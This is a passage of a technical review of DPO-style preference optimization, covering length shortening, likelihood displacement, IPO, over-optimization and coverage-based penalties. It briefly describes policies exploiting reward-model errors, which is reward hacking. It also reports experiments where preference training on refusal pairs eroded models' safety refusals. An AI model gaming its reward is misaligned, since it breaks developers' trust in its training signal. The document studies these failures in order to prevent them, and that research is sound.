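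SimPO produced the clearest case of excessive shortening. When Lu and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, the model's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer in the data promised to provide links, SimPO's model replied only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers over the SFT model's in 79% of comparisons, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee that useful content has survived. On the Reddit summaries, where missing information is easier to notice, SimPO won only 33% of comparisons. SamPO won 66%, but its summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

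The best evidence that answers can get shorter without getting worse comes from human judges. Lu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 480,000 preference examples and had 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or not. SamPO's answers were acceptable 78.2% of the time, DPO's 72.0% and the SFT model's 70.0%. SamPO's largest advantage over DPO was in logical reasoning, where 83.6% of its answers were acceptable, compared with 73.3% of DPO's. Lu and colleagues don't report answer lengths for this test, so it is better evidence that SamPO is a good training method than that short answers can be good.

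### What SimPO loses without a reference model

Meng and colleagues' runs without a reference model took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than DPO runs that didn't compute the reference log-probabilities in advance.

SimPO's drawback is that its loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. Suppose the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −1.1 per token and the rejected one −0.6. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the pair starts with a weight of 0.88, and training must shift the two averages by a combined 1.0 per token to reach the target margin. DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 reaches a margin of 1.5 on 200-token answers with a combined shift of only 0.075 per token. SimPO can therefore keep changing the policy long after DPO's weight has shrunk.

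Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse. In practice, they found a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, which they credit to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. Tülu 2 13B's GSM8K score fell 11 points after SimPO training, which may be an example of such a decline. But Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same for every method, so poor tuning could also be responsible.

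Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, suggest a different drawback. By Bayes' rule, an answer's log-probability combines its relevance to the prompt with how common it is across prompts. A bland reply such as "That's a great question" is common after many prompts, so it can score well without being informative. They argue that DPO's reference model cancels this advantage, because both the policy and the reference model assign the bland reply a high probability.

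The argument is weaker than it looks because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the subtraction initially cancels relevance as well. A bland chosen answer also has a high SimPO score from the start, which lowers its weight in training. Benchmark results are inconclusive, since SimPO scored 2.5 to 4.9 points below DPO on IFEval in Liao and colleagues' tests but 4 to 9 points above it in Lu and colleagues' tests.

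Liao and colleagues' own method, RMiPO, keeps SimPO's length normalization but gives each pair its own target margin. It compares how much the prompt raises the log-probability of each answer, and writes $\Delta$ for the chosen answer's increase minus the rejected one's. The target is then

$$\gamma(x,y_w,y_l)=\gamma_{\min}+(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\Delta)}$$

The target is close to $\gamma_{\min}$ when the prompt strongly favors the chosen answer, so the pair soon loses influence, but it stays at $\gamma_{\max}$ when the prompt favors the rejected answer. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMiPO had a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. The SimPO and DPO figures match those of Meng and colleagues exactly in all four settings, so they probably come from the 2024 paper and aren't an independent test. The published comparison also gives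 no answer lengths, so it doesn't show whether RMiPO's answers are any shorter.

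## Why can DPO make the preferred answers less likely?

DPO often makes the chosen answers less likely than they were before training, and the remedies for length were not designed to prevent this. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. In the earlier worked pair, with $\beta$ at 0.1, log-ratios of −5 for the chosen answer and −20 for the rejected one gave the same loss as +5 and −10, even though a log-ratio of −5 means the chosen answer is about 148 times less likely than under the reference model.

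During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall along with the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Several groups had already reported it, and the drop Lambert logged in a small Olmo model is another example.

Probabilities sum to 1, so other answers must gain what the chosen and rejected answers lose. For a long answer, the loss is tiny. A log-probability of −120 is a probability of about $10^{-52}$, and dividing that by 148 frees almost no probability for other answers. But the same parameter changes alter the probabilities of everything else the model might write, including thousands of answers that resemble the chosen one. Whether displacement does harm depends on which other answers become more likely.

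### How pushing one answer down can lower both

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out what a small step does to each answer. Apart from a positive factor that both share, the changes are

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\propto\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

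The term $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much changing one answer's log-probability also changes the other's. It is usually positive in fine-tuning, because both answers are fluent replies to the same prompt. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The term is then 1.2, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one's by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. Both answers become less likely, but the margin grows because the rejected one falls further.

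By this formula, a step on a single pair lowers the chosen answer's probability only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient. The rejected answer's gradient can easily be larger if that answer is longer, because the gradient sums over more tokens, or if its tokens are less likely, because unlikely tokens usually have larger gradients.

The first proposed cause, from Pal and colleagues in 2024, is that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, such as two solutions to a sum that differ in one digit. The formula also helps to explain how this could happen, because the gradients of such answers point in almost the same direction. If the cosine between them is 0.99, the chosen answer becomes less likely once the rejected answer's gradient is slightly more than 1% longer than the chosen answer's.

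*Rethinking DPO* (2025) instead argues that preferred answers become less likely because the curve of the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected answer as that answer's probability shrinks. But the DPO gradient weights the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers equally, so this argument has the same flaw as the claim that summing over tokens favors length.

### Displacement with one-word answers

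Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require long answers or large datasets. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred words, and then applied DPO to a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over separate runs on ten prompts.

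| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
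| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The fourth row has the largest drop, but it is harmless because the probability went to "yes" with different capitalization or spacing. The second row is much worse because training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to agree. Similar drops occurred in base models without SFT, so SFT can't be the only cause.

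DPO can make preferred answers less likely because of how a model scores its next token. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points in that direction.

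In an invented example, each word has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for how ordinary the word is. "No" is at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, 0) and "Yes" at (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +3, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −3. The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and the remaining direction matches "Yes" better than "No".

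The example leaves out that DPO also changes the token vectors, which pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, the chosen token could never become less likely in this setting.

### Similar internal representations

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues combine them into a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $E_w$ and $E_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected answers,

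$$\text{CHES}=E_w\cdot E_l-\lVert E_w\rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer to become less likely, $g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. A high score predicts displacement, and computing it takes one pass through the data and no training.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. In all three models, the higher the group's score, the more the likelihood of the chosen answers fell. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen answers became more likely. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two answers' final embeddings predicted the outcome.

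That counts against edit distance as a general explanation. But UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, so few of its pairs are as similar as two solutions that differ in one digit, and the test is weaker evidence about pairs that similar.

The CHES score also partly measures length. Nearly all the dot products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had rejected answers longer than the chosen ones. The comparison did not include length difference as a predictor, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add beyond length.

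### The push on unlikely answers

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect" that occurs when gradient descent lowers a token's log-probability. The update reduces that token's score and raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

The table shows one such step for four invented tokens, with a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training.

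| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet A gains more than ten, nearly all of it from B and C. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over all the others. In offline data, the rejected answer often comes from another model and is unlikely under the policy, so DPO resembles the middle column. If the chosen answer is also unlikely, it can lose probability, as B and C do, while the policy's most likely answer gains.

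Ren and Sutherland tracked the chosen and rejected answers and various similar ones, and none of them became more likely during DPO. They suggest that the probability went to the model's most likely outputs, which may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. They also found that displacement gets worse after longer SFT, as one would expect if SFT concentrates probability on fewer outputs before DPO begins.

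Squeezing can't explain the one-word results. When both answers follow exactly the same text, the push on the chosen token lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability, which cancels the squeezing from the rejected token. Squeezing therefore occurs only at positions where the two answers have already diverged. The two explanations cover different parts of the problem, and both can apply to a long answer.

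DPO should therefore do less damage when the rejected answers are ones the policy might write. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tests a simple way to arrange this, adding the rejected answers to the SFT data so that they are more likely when DPO starts. This teaches the model answers it should avoid, but other answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the curvature of the loss instead. In its analysis, the updates that make rejected answers less likely also make the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The paper proposes an optimizer that favors flatter regions of the loss.

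### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from an attempt to make models safer. Razin and colleagues took Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two answers from each model to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a small reward model to choose when both answers had the same label. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the pairs made from its own answers.

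| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on the held-out prompts were similar. No helpfulness data trained the model against refusing, since it should have refused every prompt in the training set.

This probably happened because the models already refused so often. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO was pushing the probability of one refusal up and that of a very similar one down, as it did with "No" and "Never". Probability moved from refusals to compliant answers. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs where neither answer was a refusal, and the refusal rate still fell.

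The answers came from the models being trained, so sampling fresh pairs at the start isn't enough to prevent displacement. A developer who wants to improve an already cautious model is likely to produce this kind of data. But these were small models from 2024, trained only on unsafe prompts. A general preference dataset contains far fewer such pairs, and the experiment doesn't establish how much they would matter there.

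### Mathematics and the added likelihood term

In mathematics, an answer close to the right one may be simply wrong, so one might expect displacement to be costly. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama 2 70B Chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then added to the DPO loss the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen solution, divided by its length:

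$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| The same, after four rounds with new samples | 81.6% |

Standard DPO made the chosen solutions less likely during training, especially when SFT came first, but the added term made them more likely. SFT alone raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones. The combined loss kept the correct solutions likely and widened the gap in probability between them and the incorrect ones.

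The added term matters most late in training, on pairs that DPO has already separated. For a 200-token solution, it pushes the chosen log-probability up with a strength of $1/200$, or 0.005. At the start of training, DPO's own push is $\beta$ times the weight of 0.5, or 0.05, so the added term is only a tenth as strong. By the time the margin reaches 5, DPO's push has shrunk to 0.0007, and the added term is about seven times as strong.

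The 11-point gain doesn't prove that displacement held standard DPO back, because the term also trains the model to imitate correct solutions. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) says only that the fall in likelihood is believed to hurt reasoning. DPO doesn't always lower math scores. It raised Llama 2's score, as described above, and length-normalized DPO nearly tripled Olmo 3 32B Instruct's AIME score.

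### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed a more selective correction, called DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin $m$, but only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m-\beta\lambda\max(0,\,-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w))\big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda=5$, the two cases from the beginning no longer have the same loss. When the log-ratios are +5 and −10, the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.201. When they are −5 and −20, the penalty is 2.5, which lowers the margin from 1.5 to −1.0 and raises the loss to 1.313.

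When the chosen answer's probability falls below its starting value, DPO-Positive's loss multiplies the answer's log-ratio by $1+\lambda$. Razin and colleagues show that giving the chosen answer more weight than the rejected one adds an upward push on its log-probability, as the SFT term does. DPO-Positive removes this extra push once the probability returns to its starting value, so it mainly prevents declines, whereas the SFT term keeps pushing the probability up throughout training.

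### Separate control of the two gradients

Chen and colleagues generalize these corrections by letting the weights on the two gradients differ. Write $d_w$ and $d_l$ for the weights, $\rho$ for the cosine between the gradients, and $R$ for $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$. If $\rho$ is positive, a small step lowers the rejected answer without lowering the chosen one when

$$\rho R\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{R}{\rho}$$

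In the earlier example, $\rho$ was 0.6 and $R$ was 2, so the ratio has to lie between 1.2 and 3.3 for the preferred answer to become more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is too low, so both answers become less likely. Above 3.3, both would become more likely. An added likelihood term can push the ratio past 3.3, because the ratio grows as DPO's weights shrink. As the gradients become more alike, $\rho$ approaches 1 and the range shrinks to nothing, so no choice of weights can do much to raise one of two nearly identical answers while lowering the other.

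KTO also gives good and bad answers separate weights, but lowering the probability of a bad answer can still lower the probability of a good answer with a similar gradient.

Reward calibration, Chen and colleagues' method, rescales the two gradients during training to keep their ratio near $R$, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The method estimates gradient lengths from the output layer alone, and it lengthened training of Mistral 7B from about 11 hours to 11.4.

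In the main result, Mistral 7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 with DPO to 36.4 with calibration. This gain is hard to attribute to less displacement. The DPO model scored 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, about what random guessing would give, yet it scored a normal 37.6 on GSM8K. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks also match, to two decimals, those of a failed run with a different method, which suggests a fault in the run or the evaluation.

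On Qwen2.5 7B, which is a fairer test, calibration raised DPO's average from 44.8 to 45.3 and its GSM8K score from 34.7 to 35.7. The GSM8K gain is smaller than the standard error of 1.3. Calibration changes the likelihoods as intended, but its benefit in benchmark scores looks small when ordinary DPO already works.

### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the KL penalty. If $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the KL divergence is the average of $t\log t$ over the reference model's answers. The function $t\log t$ is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. This minimum does no harm when the penalty covers every possible answer, because the probabilities still have to sum to 1.

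But they prove that the DPO loss follows both from the intended objective and from one whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under the second objective, the best policy reduces each answer in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The proof concerns optimal policies, so it shows that DPO permits displacement, not that gradient descent will produce it.

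Their solution replaces $t\log t$ with another function $f$, which changes the margin to

$$\beta\,f'(t_w)-\beta\,f'(t_l)$$

For the derivation to work, the slope of $f$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. To resist displacement, $f$ must have its minimum at $t=1$ or above. SquaredPO is the loss that results from choosing $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at exactly 1.

Under SquaredPO, an answer's score is $\beta(\log t)/t$, so it drops steeply once the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and the chosen answer unchanged, a margin of 1.5 requires the rejected answer's log-ratio to fall only to about −2, compared with −15 in DPO. Raising the chosen answer's probability above the reference model's adds at most 0.04 to its score, so this loss does more to keep chosen answers from becoming less likely than to make them more likely.

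Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the untrained model.

| Epochs | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

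The comparison used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for both losses, a tenth of DPO's usual default. At that value, DPO needs a gap of 150 between the log-ratios to reach a margin of 1.5, whereas SquaredPO needs a rejected log-ratio of only about −3.7. A very weak constraint may therefore explain some of DPO's decline, and a larger $\beta$ might have prevented it. SquaredPO wasn't tuned either, and after one epoch neither method had improved much on the starting model. The comparison covered only one model and one dataset. Pipano and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition is necessary but not proven sufficient.

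### Removing similar pairs, or using them differently

The refusal experiment gives the clearest comparison between changing the loss and changing the data. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when more pairs were kept.

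Discarding at least 85% of the data is a large loss, though these pairs were unusually poor. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer could select many of the same examples using only the labels. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labeled answers from various models, so that set needed no filter.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering also discards useful information in similar pairs. Their method, ComPO, applies a standard loss to the clear pairs. For the others, it makes small random changes to the output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. This uses the rejected answer without following the gradient that makes both answers less likely. They report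 better length-controlled win rates on models from five families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

### When displacement is harmless

Sometimes the chosen answer should become less likely. In the three-answer example, the optimal policy cut the probability of answer A from 60% to 28% because B and C were better. If a labeler had chosen A over an even worse answer, the optimal policy would still have made A less likely. This often applies to offline data, where the chosen answer may be worse than what the model could already write.

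Displacement is also harmless when the probability moves to equally good answers, such as paraphrases. Razin and colleagues think this is common in general instruction following, since DPO improves models there even though the chosen answers become less likely. Displacement is most dangerous when a small change reverses an answer's meaning or correctness, or when both answers in most pairs share the behavior the developer wants to keep.

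Suppressing the push on rejected answers altogether would also remove a benefit. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO gradient and measures whether each moves the model toward its final state after training. On prompts unlike the training data, the push on rejected answers worked against that movement early in training but contributed to it later. This may be part of why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

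Gopalan and colleagues found cases where displacement occurs at the exact minimum of the loss, so even a perfect optimizer wouldn't always prevent it. The logged log-probabilities don't show whether displacement is harmful, so a developer should also check the model's behavior directly, for instance by counting refusals before and after training.

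## What goes wrong when DPO's assumptions do not hold?

DPO's derivation assumes that the labels show how often people prefer one answer to another, that the preference pairs cover the answers that matter, and that the network can express the optimal policy. Real training rarely meets these conditions. The resulting failures can occur even at the minimum of the DPO loss, so a better optimizer wouldn't prevent them.

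### When one answer always wins

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the KL penalty stops working. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, using the formula for the optimal policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers equals the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite when the preference is unanimous. In the optimal policy, the gap between the answers' log-ratios is the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so it is also infinite, however large $\beta$ is.

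| Share preferring the better answer | Reward gap | Log-ratio gap at $\beta=0.1$ | Log-ratio gap at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 4.60 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At 100%, the worse answer should have a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is.

Small samples make this situation common even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the better answer. If three people compare the two, there is a 51% chance that they all choose it, in which case the data show a 100% preference. A pair with only one label always shows a 100% preference. On a typical preference dataset, $\beta$ therefore affects how quickly the policy moves towards the extreme, but not where it should stop.

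Azar and colleagues suggest that classical RLHF is less affected because its reward model underfits the labels. The rewards stay finite, partly because developers regularize the reward model, so the KL penalty still has an effect when they train the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection, though stopping training early is a partial substitute.

### IPO's finite target

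Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the use of log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds that the policy's answer beats an answer from the data, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a win probability from 99% to 99.3% adds about as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 60%.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1. For preference pairs, this leads to a squared loss:

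$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The coefficient $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target gap between the log-ratios is 5 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by about 148. The table compares the two losses on a single pair, with both coefficients at 0.1. A positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

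| Log-ratio gap | DPO loss | DPO push | IPO loss | IPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | +0.050 | 25 | +10 |
| 5 | 0.474 | +0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.201 | +0.018 | 100 | −20 |
| 50 | 0.007 | +0.001 | 2,025 | −90 |

When the data contain conflicting verdicts from raters, the IPO loss is lowest at a smaller gap. With 80% agreement, the best gap is 3 nats, because four targets of +5 and one of −5 average to 3. If a small sample happens to be unanimous, IPO's best gap rises from 3 to 5 nats, while DPO's rises from 13.9 to infinity.

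Because IPO's target is fixed, the policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. This happens when the reference model favors the rejected answer by more than 5 nats. In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −120 and −110, IPO would close only half of the 10-nat difference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but does not keep either one close to its reference probability, so both answers can still become less likely.

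Azar and colleagues found that IPO avoided DPO's overfitting on small artificial problems with a few options and no text. Results on language models are mixed. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, where IPO scored 31.7% and DPO 27.1%. When they trained on questions from the exam, the scores were almost equal (47.2% and 46.6%). In *POPI* (2025), a method for adapting answers to individual users, IPO and DPO also performed about equally. IPO's clearest advantage is that it limits how far the policy moves, which matters most in long runs or with a small $\beta$.

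### Quality rises and then falls

Over-optimization occurs when the training objective keeps improving while the answers get worse. Researchers had already measured it in RLHF, where the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in methods without a reward model, comparing DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss is $\max(0,\,1-m)$ for a margin $m$, so it stops pushing the margin up once $m$ reaches 1.

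They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, after SFT on the same task. They ran each combination of loss and model size with seven different values of $\beta$. At several points in training, they measured the KL divergence from the reference model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

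For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. With a small $\beta$, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch, after which the KL divergence kept growing while the win rate dropped. A win rate over 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so the repeated pattern is better evidence than any single checkpoint.

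The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model, and its performance declined almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO. IPO also reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same $\beta$, while SLiC behaved much like DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

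$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. If $b$ is positive, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results support a peak and a decline more than this exact equation.

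For DPO and SLiC, the usual training statistics (the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly) had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Developers therefore have to sample and judge answers during training, which brings back some of the computation that DPO avoids by not generating text.

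A length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so longer answers are only one form of over-optimization. DPO and SLiC showed similar patterns with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues. All of these models are small by current standards, and GPT-4 Turbo's judgments are an imperfect measure of quality.

### How this happens without a reward model

DPO never scores new answers during training, so the policy can't exploit scoring errors as it can in PPO. But DPO calculates its implicit reward from the policy's own probabilities, so if the implicit reward for an unseen answer is too high, the policy already produces that answer too often.

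The DPO loss permits many such errors. In the earlier example, a policy that put 90% of its probability on an unseen answer had the same loss as the optimal policy. IPO and SLiC have the same weakness because they also depend only on the gap between two log-ratios.

Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a toy problem where a small recurrent network chooses a path through a tree, with three branches at each step. After SFT on three paths, they trained the network on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that were not in the data. Repeated DPO runs moved it in different ways, as expected when many policies have the same loss. Training on one pair is an extreme case, but a language model's dataset is also tiny compared with the number of possible answers.

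This may explain why quality can rise before it falls. Early in training, the network applies what it learns from the pairs to similar answers, and most of its output still resembles the reference model's. Later steps widen gaps between preferred and rejected answers that are already wide enough, and their side effects on unseen answers accumulate with no data to correct them.

### Coverage and a stronger penalty

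More data would help, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that DPO also makes poor use of the data it has. They measure how well the data cover a policy with the coefficient

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This assumes that the answers in the data come from the reference model. A high coefficient means that the policy often produces answers that are rare in the data, so estimates of their rewards are unreliable. The reference model has a coefficient of 1. In the three-answer example, the coefficient is about 1.8 for the optimal policy and about 8.1 for the policy that puts 90% on answer C.

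KL divergence grows far more slowly than the coverage coefficient. Suppose a policy gives a 10% probability to an answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. The KL divergence is only about 1.06, so at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.11 units of reward. If the estimated reward for that answer is 2 units too high, the error adds 0.2 units to the policy's average estimated reward, which is more than the penalty subtracts. The policy's coverage coefficient is about 10,000, so a penalty based on it would rule the change out.

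Chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), the method that Huang and colleagues propose, adds such a penalty. The chi-squared divergence is equivalent to $C^\pi$ apart from a constant shift and scale. Used alone, it can make the optimal probability of an answer exactly zero, which breaks the step that expresses the reward through the policy. They therefore keep the KL penalty as well. With $t$ for an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the only change to the DPO margin is to replace $\log t$ with $t+\log t$:

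$$m_{\chi\text{PO}}=\beta\,(t_w+\log t_w)-\beta\,(t_l+\log t_l)$$

$\chi$PO also caps the size of this margin. With the extra term, the chosen answer's probability has to rise much less to reach a large margin. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed. To reach a margin of 1.5, DPO has to make the chosen answer about 3.3 million times as likely as before, while $\chi$PO has to make it only about 13 times as likely. Lowering the rejected answer's probability has almost the same effect in both methods, because $t$ is then close to zero and the logarithm dominates.

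Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, $\chi$PO's expected reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount that scales with $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C^\pi$ is the comparison policy's coefficient. The trained policy should therefore do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than the reference model. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could express. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO, a common remedy for falling likelihoods, doesn't generally provide the same protection as $\chi$PO.

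The guarantee is of little use for estimating how many pairs a developer needs. It includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards, so a range of 3 multiplies the bound by about 400. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. The proof requires that the network can express the optimal policy and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues show that no method can give this guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

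### When the network cannot express the optimum

If the network can't represent the optimal policy, unlimited data and perfect coverage don't help. Gopalan and colleagues showed in October 2025 that DPO then projects the true reward onto the rewards the network can express, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

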